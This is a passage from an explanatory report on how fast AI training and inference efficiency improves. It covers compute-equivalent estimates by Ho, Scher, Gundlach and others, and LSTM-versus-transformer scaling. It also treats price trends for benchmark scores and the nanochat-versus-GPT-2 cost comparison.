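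| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *L* | The model's loss per token |
| *E* | The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data |
| *N* and *D* | The number of parameters and the number of training tokens |
| *A* and *B* | The sizes of the losses due to having too few parameters and too little data |
| α and β | How quickly those losses shrink as *N* and *D* grow |
| *t* | The publication date, in years after a reference date |
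| *a* and *b* | How quickly better methods shrink the same losses each year |

The symbols *a* and *b* give the rate of progress. Each year of progress shrinks the second term by a factor of e^*a*, the same reduction as multiplying the number of parameters by e^(*a*/α). If α and β are both 0.1, and *a* and *b* are both 0.05, a year of progress is equivalent to using e^0.5, or 1.65, times as many parameters and 1.65 times as much data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so this is equivalent to 2.7 times as much compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every 8.3 months.

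These numbers are invented, but they are very close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They had compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

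This uncertainty becomes enormous over several years. Ho and colleagues calculate that between 2014 and 2023, better methods were worth around 22,000 times as much compute. Nine years of halvings every 8.4 months would give only about 7,400 times, and the ends of the confidence interval would give about 190 times and 17 million times. The researchers also caution that they saw no saving of even 10,000 times in their data, and that their estimate does not show that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a huge older one.

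Over the same years, the physical compute used for training grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better methods, even though they estimate that software progress was much faster than Moore's law.

### When some developers have better methods

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and could greatly bias the result.

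In the example with three invented models, suppose B's developer had better methods than A's as well as more compute, and the methods account for 8 of the 20 points between A and B. Ten times the compute then adds only 6 points, and C's 5-point lead over B is equivalent to 6.8 times the compute instead of 3.2. The fit underestimated progress because it attributed too much of B's lead over A to compute. If A's developer had the better methods instead, the fit would overestimate progress. For example, if those methods gave A a 20-point advantage, ten times the compute would add 20 points, and C's lead would be equivalent to only 1.8 times the compute.

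So if better-funded developers generally have better methods, software progress has been faster than the equation suggests. But Whitfill's correction can raise or lower the estimate, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that progress might be up to nine times slower than Ho and colleagues found. At that rate, the compute needed would take about nine years to fall to a third, instead of one.

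One remedy is to estimate the value of compute from models that share their methods and differ mainly in size. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for language models released over several years. They first needed a common scale, because developers stop using a benchmark once models score close to 100% on it. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and chose the values that best fit

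score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 12%. Some models took both an easy benchmark and a hard one, which puts the two benchmarks on the same scale and makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

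The calculation is similar to the one for models A, B and C, but uses capability instead of loss. The main estimate was that the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on which family of models is used to set the value of compute. For the main estimate, that value came from only 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. Tracking the model that reached a fixed capability with the least compute gave a factor of about 10 a year on the same scale, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400.

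### Scher's estimate and the models behind it

In December 2025, Aaron Scher argued for a faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher applied the first method to models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each target score, Scher drew a line through the models that each set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 a year in an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data.

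The rate differed greatly between the lines. The compute needed for a score of 50 fell by a factor of about 2 a year, while the compute needed for a score of 45 fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. Part of the reason is that two releases close together can imply an implausibly high annual rate. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

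In an online discussion, a critic replied that Scher's result was driven by two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people thought their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some score, almost any later model that matches it will seem to show rapid progress. The critic expected that excluding the two models would lower the estimate to about the level of earlier estimates.

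Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57× per year to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic then agreed that the original claim was wrong, but still considered the method unreliable because its results spanned a wide range and depended on choices that should hardly matter.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to interpret the number. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved performance falls. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower can train on the leading model's outputs. DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT itself. The critic added that later models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, and that reasoning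 models seem to need little compute if one counts the training but not the long chains of thought.

Scher and the critic made similar practical forecasts. A model released in September 2025 scored 65 with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher expected that a year later a model could reach that score with 20 times less compute, and the critic expected about 13 times less. Scher's broader estimate for the coming year was also a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

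### From 1.1 to 300 times a year

Anson Ho, first author of the papers on both the equation and the benchmark scale, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho called Whitfill's objection to the 2024 paper potentially devastating. Together, the error bars on the estimates for language models ranged from about a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold fall in compute per year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker had used their own method to reach one of these estimates, with a central figure of 3-fold per year. The table also includes the two older estimates for image recognition.

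| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure, times a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, first method | 1.7 | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, equation | 2.5 | Not given here |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Language models, mostly pretraining | 3 | 2 to 40 |
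| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, mostly pretraining | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up by language models | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |

Ho's best guess was that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This estimate is meant to include training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, which published estimates mostly miss because developers seldom disclose how much compute it takes. Ho also compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That implies the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

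A rate of 10 times a year is hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of close to a million. DeepSeek-V3 has several new components, but Ho doubted that they could explain such a large factor. Ho's two explanations are better training data and a few methods whose advantage grows with compute. The main evidence for the second comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

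For recent language models, the compute needed for a fixed performance seems to have fallen by a factor of several each year. The agreement between estimates is only weak support for this, since they draw on many of the same models and often rely on guesses about how much compute those models used. Forecasts should use the whole range of estimates because the differences compound. Over five years, a rate of 2 times a year comes to a factor of 32, and 50 times a year comes to more than 300 million.

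### The cost of running a model

All these figures are for training compute. The compute needed to run a model can change separately, and developers can reduce one by increasing the other. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. If a developer halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as much text, training compute doubles but each answer takes half as much compute. A long chain of thought increases the compute per answer without requiring a larger model.

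Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the price of a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price on the market. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, then fitted an equation to the rest:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × *t*

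Here *t* is time in years, and β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of price at constant performance. If β₂ is −2 and the logarithm is natural, the price falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year. On tests of science and mathematics, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Some of this fall came from cheaper chips rather than better models, and some may have come from sellers cutting their profit margins. To exclude changes in margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with downloadable weights. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. The researchers then divided the yearly fall in these models' prices by the yearly fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. That factor includes the effect of better training data as well as better methods.

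They found, however, that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and wrote longer chains of thought. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores improved only about half as fast when cost was held constant. The rise in record scores therefore reflects both falling prices and greater spending.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found a faster fall with data from 2023 onward. On five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, the lowest price of a given score fell 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents per question with one of OpenAI's o3 models in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with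 GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

That example is much faster than the average, and the rate depends on how recently a model first reached the score. Prices fell by a factor of 75 a year at first, but only 4.7 a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins. One reader also objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may understate what the answers cost to produce.

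Roodman's 13 and Gundlach and colleagues' 3 are therefore compatible. The 13 is based on what buyers pay, so it includes the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition, while the 3 is an estimate of what better models contributed.

Prices per token can give even larger figures. Epoch AI earlier found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark and score, and by a factor of 40 a year for GPT-4's level on a set of science questions. Gundlach and colleagues explain their lower figures partly by the extra tokens that newer models write. If a newer model's price per token is a tenth as high but it writes five times as many tokens, the answer costs half as much.

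Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall across 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell 0.73 log points a year, a factor of about 2.1. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens faster than the price per token fell. The number of tokens alone can't explain the gap between the estimates, since Gundlach and Roodman also allowed for it. A more likely reason is that they followed the cheapest models for each score, while Zhu's index covers more of the market. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates fell by almost half when they included all models.

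When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the annual rate changed by 0.49 log points, or a factor of 1.6. So a benchmark can show which model is better and still give a misleading rate of progress.

### The assumption that older methods could catch up

The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25-fold reduction in the compute needed for a fixed performance, which their table shows up to 2018, to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They interpret this as how much more compute it would have taken to reach the abilities of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters and data but no better ideas. Nobody did this, so it is unknown whether that much compute would have been enough, or whether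 any amount would have been.

The 44-fold saving needs no such assumption, because its target is a level of performance that AlexNet actually reached. For the same reason, it leaves out whatever made AlexNet better than earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown think this omission is large. They suggest that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They add that for a comparison with brute-force search, the factor would be astronomical and may not be meaningful.

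Ho and colleagues' equation has this assumption built in. Their preferred version leaves out *E* because the data were too noisy to estimate it, so the predicted loss approaches zero as *N* and *D* grow, whatever the date. According to the equation, a recurrent network from 2014 could reach any loss above zero if it were large enough and had enough data. Suppose that such a network in fact levels off at a loss of 2.6. If the curve is fitted only to smaller networks with losses above 3, it will continue below 2.6 and give a finite compute-equivalent gain at 2.5, where no finite gain exists.

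Putting *E* back would not solve this, because the equation gives every method the same *E*. The form of the equation guarantees that the answer to the matching question is yes. It is therefore circular to cite the 22,000-fold figure, or any annual rate that rests on such a fit, as evidence that AI has improved only in efficiency.

More data on released models would not help much either. As Epoch AI notes, such data can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the techniques of the time. To find out, someone has to train the older design at several sizes and see whether its loss falls as fast as the newer design's.

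## Recurrent networks and transformers: an advantage that grows with scale

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on the LSTM, a recurrent network that was a standard design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. At the sizes they trained, the LSTM's loss fell more slowly with compute than the transformer's, so the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grew with scale. One likely reason is that the two designs store earlier text differently.

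### How each design stores a text

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM (long short-term memory) in 1997. Like other recurrent networks, it carries a fixed set of numbers along the text, and each number sits in a memory cell. At every token the network computes "gates", values between 0 and 1 that control how the cell changes:

new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate value

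Suppose one cell records whether a quotation is open. At an opening quotation mark, the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is 1, so the cell becomes 1. At ordinary words, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell keeps its value. A closing mark resets it to 0. The forget gate also helps with training, because a value near 1 preserves the signal that travels back through the cell to earlier tokens. The signal is multiplied by the gate's value at each step, so after 100 tokens a value of 0.9 leaves 0.003% of the signal, while 0.99 leaves 37%.

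This memory never grows, and the network has to process the tokens in order, because each step needs the result of the one before.

A transformer keeps a record of every token instead. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each earlier token, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for that earlier token. It then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, which turns the scores into weights. With three earlier tokens and scores of 4, 1 and 0, the weights are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The output is the weighted average of the values, so here it comes almost entirely from the first token. A layer usually has several "heads" that each do this calculation, and each can pick out different information.

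This record grows with the text, and so does the number of comparisons. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons per head, and one of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million.

### Copying a long string

A small LSTM can keep track of the five cups through any number of instructions, which a transformer probably can't do without writing out steps. Transformers have the advantage at copying. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that no model with a fixed-size memory, such as an LSTM, can copy arbitrarily long strings.

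The proof is a counting argument. Once the model has read the string, everything it writes depends only on the contents of its memory. If the memory has *S* possible states, the model can produce at most *S* different outputs. There are *D*ᴸ strings of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *D*, so the share it copies correctly is at most *S*/*D*ᴸ. For example, a memory of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the memory has room for about 2,050 tokens. Each further token divides the best possible success rate by 50,000. Adding parameters or computation per step doesn't raise this limit unless it also enlarges the memory.

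A two-layer transformer can copy a string by taking the last few tokens it has written, finding the same sequence in the original, and writing the token that follows. This can fail only if the sequence occurs more than once in the original. In a string of 300 random letters, the chance that some five-letter sequence repeats is below 300²/26⁵, or about 0.8%. The width the transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

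The transformer still needs memory proportional to the string's length, which Jelassi and colleagues note is close to the minimum for any method. Its advantage is that this memory grows without new parameters. As with Feng and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, no single recurrent network is large enough for every length, so the gap across all lengths is in expressivity.

In practice, the gap appears well before the memory is full. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than Mamba, a modern design with a fixed-size memory, and the LSTM did not learn the task. The LSTM had only 40 million parameters, against 160 million for the others, because larger LSTMs were hard to train. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba and the LSTM failed on strings only slightly longer, while a transformer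 with a suitable way of encoding positions copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

They also compared language models trained on the same large text collection. The Mamba models predicted text slightly better than transformers of similar size. But a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. A model can therefore have a low average prediction loss and still have a weak memory.

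The order of the information matters too. In a related task, the model had to find a short sequence in a string and write what followed it. The fixed-memory models did very well on strings longer than those they were trained on when the sequence came before the string, because they could discard everything that didn't match. They did poorly when the sequence came afterward, because any part of the string might be needed.

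Ordinary text shows a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same web pages, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later tokens, where there was more preceding text to use. This is some evidence that no finite multiple of size would let an LSTM catch up on long texts, but it is not strong, because LSTMs that fall behind at the sizes tested could still catch up at a much larger size.

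### The number of examples needed

A design that can represent a lookup may still need many examples to learn it. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proved that recurrent networks need far more examples than transformers to learn one such task, even with unlimited compute.

The input is a list of *N* items. Each item contains some data and the positions of *q* other items, and the correct output at each item is a fixed function of the data at those positions. In the simplest case, *q* is 1, and item 5 might point to item 17. The positions change with every input, so the network has to learn to follow them.

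| Design | Examples needed when each item has its own positions | Examples needed when all items share the same positions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with *q* heads | Almost independent of *N* | Almost independent of *N* |
| Recurrent network | At least *N* to some fixed power | Almost independent of *N* |
| Fully connected network | At least proportional to *N* | At least proportional to *N* |

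The recurrent networks here read the list in both directions. If each item has its own positions, they still have to remember nearly the whole list, because any item might be needed later. If all items share the same positions, they can remember only the few items at those positions, as Mamba could when the sequence came first.

The recurrent network's need for memory also increases the number of training examples it needs, because it affects the size of the weights. A recurrent network that solves the task for every input needs weights whose overall size grows at least roughly as fast as √*N*, while memorizing a small training set takes smaller weights. A learner that picks the smallest weights that fit the training data will therefore memorize until the number of examples is large enough relative to *N*.

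The proof applies to learners with this preference for small weights, and it doesn't specify the fixed power. The result for transformers concerns the best-fitting weights within a size limit, which gradient descent may not find. In small experiments, though, the number of examples needed grew with *N* much as the theory predicts. If examples are the resource in the matching question, the multiple that a recurrent network needs grows without limit as the list gets longer.

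### Training both designs at several sizes

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach's team, compared recurrent networks and transformers on ordinary text. The same team produced the price estimates in *The Price of Progress*. The latest version of the study revises its results, and earlier accounts, including Epoch AI's, quote the older gains of 6.3, 26 and over 20,000.

The team first measured the smaller improvements developers have made to transformers. They replaced one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

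| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding positions (rotary) | 1.44 |
| A newer non-linearity (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling signals | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05 |

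These gains don't multiply. When the team reverted four components at once to imitate a 2017 transformer, the newer model's advantage was a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, the total gain at this loss was a factor of 7.9, compared with a predicted 21.7.

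They then trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. (The study gives these thresholds as 3.4 and 2.5, because it first subtracts 1.9, its estimate of the loss that no model can avoid.)

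### Why the gain grows

Call the loss above 1.9 the excess loss. The team found that it falls roughly as a power of compute, but with a different power for each design. Suppose the older design has an excess loss of *aC*^−α after *C* FLOP, and the newer one has *bK*^−β after *K* FLOP. They perform equally well when

*aC*^−α = *bK*^−β, so *K* = (*b*/*a*)^(1/β) × *C*^(α/β)

The gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

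*C*/*K* = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1−α/β)

If α and β are equal, *C* drops out, so the gain is the same at every scale. If β is twice α, the gain grows as the square root of *C*.

For the LSTM, the fitted values are *a* = 39.7 and α = 0.067. For the 2017-style transformer they are *b* = 74.9 and β = 0.089. (The modern transformer's exponent is 0.093, so the newer components hardly changed the slope.) The gain is then about 0.0008 × *C*^0.247:

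| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 22 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 70 |
| 10²² | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 220 |
| 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²² | 1,400 |

Each hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly triples the gain. The last row starts from the transformer's compute instead, using 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study's figure for a notable model of 2023. Forecasters usually know the newer model's compute, *K*, and in terms of *K* the gain is (*a*/*b*)^(1/α) × *K*^(β/α−1), or about 0.000077 × *K*^0.33. The same 10²² FLOP gives a gain of 220 if it is the LSTM's compute, but nearly 1,300 if it is the transformer's.

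Because the curves have different slopes, they also cross somewhere. A design with a steeper curve can perform the same as or worse than its rival in small experiments and still perform much better in a large training run.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

The gain of 1,400 depends on developers having divided their compute well between a larger model and more data. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed budget can increase the number of parameters (*N*) only by reducing the number of tokens (*D*).

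Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase in compute on model size. They estimated that the best *N* grows as *C*^0.73 and the best *D* as *C*^0.27, so ten times the compute should go into a model 5.4 times as large with 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They trained a model called Chinchilla to test this, and the rule is now called Chinchilla scaling. Later work traced the earlier estimate to the use of small models, a parameter count that left out the token embedding table, and a warm-up period that was the same length in every run.

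Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted equation allows a comparison:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it gives:

| Division of the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan scaling | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla rule of thumb (20 tokens per parameter) | 10 billion | 208 billion | 2.13 |
| The equation's own optimum | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 2.12 |

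The first model is much too large for its data. The shortage of data accounts for 0.43 of its loss and the limited number of parameters for only 0.09. With the best division of compute between parameters and data, 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP would reach the same loss of 2.22, which is 3.7 times less compute. At 10²³ FLOP the saving is a factor of about 7, so this gain also depends on scale, even though the design of the network hasn't changed.

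### Progress measured from different starting points

Gundlach's team combined these results to reconstruct the progress from 2012 to 2023, at the 2023 level of compute:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352 |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two factors multiply to about 1,300, close to the 1,400 that the rounded coefficients give. "Everything else" includes an estimated factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000, which is 6.5 times the total here. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and errors in the extrapolation could all contribute to the difference.

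Most of this progress required more compute as well as better ideas. The study assumes that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If the gain over the LSTM grows as *K*^0.33, it rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year even without new inventions. The gain of a mixture-of-experts model over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress measured against the transformer is zero. Both rates are correct for the same models, so an annual rate is hard to interpret without a reference model.

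The estimated gain also depends on the reference scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the study estimates a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years, so a university group with a small budget would have gained more from waiting for better chips than from all the new methods in the study.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs ended at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI objects that the scale-dependence may change with scale. The total is also very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When the team changed this difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

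Other estimates support a large gap at moderate scale. At 2017 levels of compute, the team's curves give a gain of 77, compared with 60 from Ho and colleagues and 20 to 50 from Sanderson and colleagues at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Evidence on the slopes is more mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improve faster than LSTMs on speech data too, but some earlier studies found that the choice of architecture hardly affected the scaling exponent.

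A second objection is that the LSTM had only one layer. The team tested two layers and got worse results at every size, with a flatter curve. That supports using one layer in networks of up to 20 million parameters, but it is weak evidence about a network a thousand times larger, which would probably have more layers. Training also sent error signals back through only 32 tokens, which may have made it harder for the LSTM to learn longer connections. On the other hand, the texts were only 128 tokens long, so the transformer had little chance to benefit from its larger memory. The team acknowledges that more thorough tuning could improve the LSTM's curve, since researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

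The fit also assumes that both designs would eventually approach the same loss of 1.9. Like Ho and colleagues' equation, it therefore assumes that the older design could match the newer one. If the LSTM would level off at a higher loss, 352 could be far too small.

### Newer recurrent networks

If recurrence itself caused the LSTM's flatter curve, newer recurrent networks should fall behind transformers too. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* with xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM that stores its memory in matrices and can process a whole text in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP each, which exceeds the 2023 level of compute to which Gundlach's team had to extrapolate.

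At every level of compute tested, xLSTM, a recurrent network, had a lower loss than a transformer built like Meta's Llama 2. The main reason seems to be that the same amount of compute can train a larger xLSTM, because the compute needed to read a text grows in proportion to its length for xLSTM but with the square of its length for attention. The best models of both designs had similar losses when they had the same number of parameters. In tests with 16,000 tokens of input, xLSTM also took 30–50% less time to produce its first token than a transformer of the same size.

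Three of the five researchers, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, which publishes the xLSTM code. They compared xLSTM only with a standard transformer, not with a mixture-of-experts model. But if the result replicates, recurrence cannot be the whole reason the old LSTM scaled poorly. The factor of 352 is relative to one particular recurrent network, and a better one might have closed much of the gap.

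The limit on copying still applies to xLSTM, since its memory has a fixed size like the LSTM's. Beck and colleagues measured prediction loss and speed but not copying or retrieval, and Jelassi and colleagues had already found that Mamba could beat transformers on prediction loss and still do much worse at copying and retrieval. If Merrill and Sabharwal are right about parallel designs, xLSTM models that process text in parallel may also have lost the old LSTM's ability to follow the five cups through instructions of any length.

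Jelassi and colleagues recommend hybrids, which add some form of attention to a recurrent network so that it can retrieve exact details from earlier text. Poli and colleagues found in 2024 that such hybrids can improve on transformers. Only the attention layers in a hybrid need memory that grows with the text, and the other layers can summarize the text with a fixed amount of computation per token.

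## From GPT-2 to nanochat: how much of the gain is better data

Gundlach's team trained its LSTMs and transformers on the same kind of web text, so its estimates leave out any gain from choosing better text. A comparison between two transformers trained seven years apart suggests that this gain is large.

OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Training took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which comes to about $43,000 at $8 an hour per chip. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy used nanochat, a small open-source training program, to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The run took about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for about $24 an hour, so it cost $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2.

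Karpathy has since made the run cheaper. Most of these figures come from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, and the last row comes from programmerraja's guide, *Nanochat*.

| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 3.04 | $73 | First record |
| February 2 | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit numbers in most calculations |
| February 5 | 2.76 | $66 | More text per training step |
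| March 3 | 2.02 | $48 | A different text collection, Nvidia's ClimbMix |
| March 9 | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by AI agents |
| March 14 | 1.65 | $40 | Further changes found by AI agents |

The last run cost nearly 1,100 times less than GPT-2, and it still held the record when RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026) summarized the project in June. The largest step, a 27% cut in training time, came when the training data changed. Karpathy had already tried three other datasets, and each had made the results worse.

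Small differences in score between runs mean little. Karpathy ran the March 3 version seven times, and its scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the runs scored below GPT-2's 0.2565, although the average of all seven was slightly above it.

### A guess at where the 600-fold saving came from

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggested how the saving in the January run might break down:

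| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods, such as the architecture and optimizer | 5 |
| Better engineering, which does the same calculation faster | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Product | 600 |

Only the first factor, computing power per dollar, rests on a measured trend. It grew about 30% a year, which compounds to about 6.3 times over seven years. Byrnes chose the other three factors to match the total, and wrote that the split was unchecked. The case for a large data factor is that nanochat's training data suits the tests better. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational text, and the tests measure knowledge and reasoning.

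Byrnes's factors for better learning methods and better data, which both reduce the FLOP needed, multiply to 40. We can partly check this by comparing the FLOP used to train GPT-2 and nanochat. nanochat's January run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, but *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives two estimates. Karpathy's figure of 100 billion tokens implies 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 21 times as much as nanochat. Epoch AI's database assumes about twice as many passes, which raises the ratio to 44. A combined factor of 40 is therefore plausible, but this comparison can't show how much of it comes from methods and how much from data.

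### Crossing each year's methods with each year's text

Separating the effect of design from the effect of text requires training old and new designs on both old and new text. Beren Millidge proposed this experiment in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and predicted that most of the gain would come from the text. Millidge's main example was Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training text included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge acknowledged that the essay gave no detailed evidence.

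In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer, the initial weights and the schedule for the size of training steps. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, which is close to GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb.

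They trained combinations of the two at five levels of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each level they tried several model sizes to find the best division of compute between parameters and tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length.

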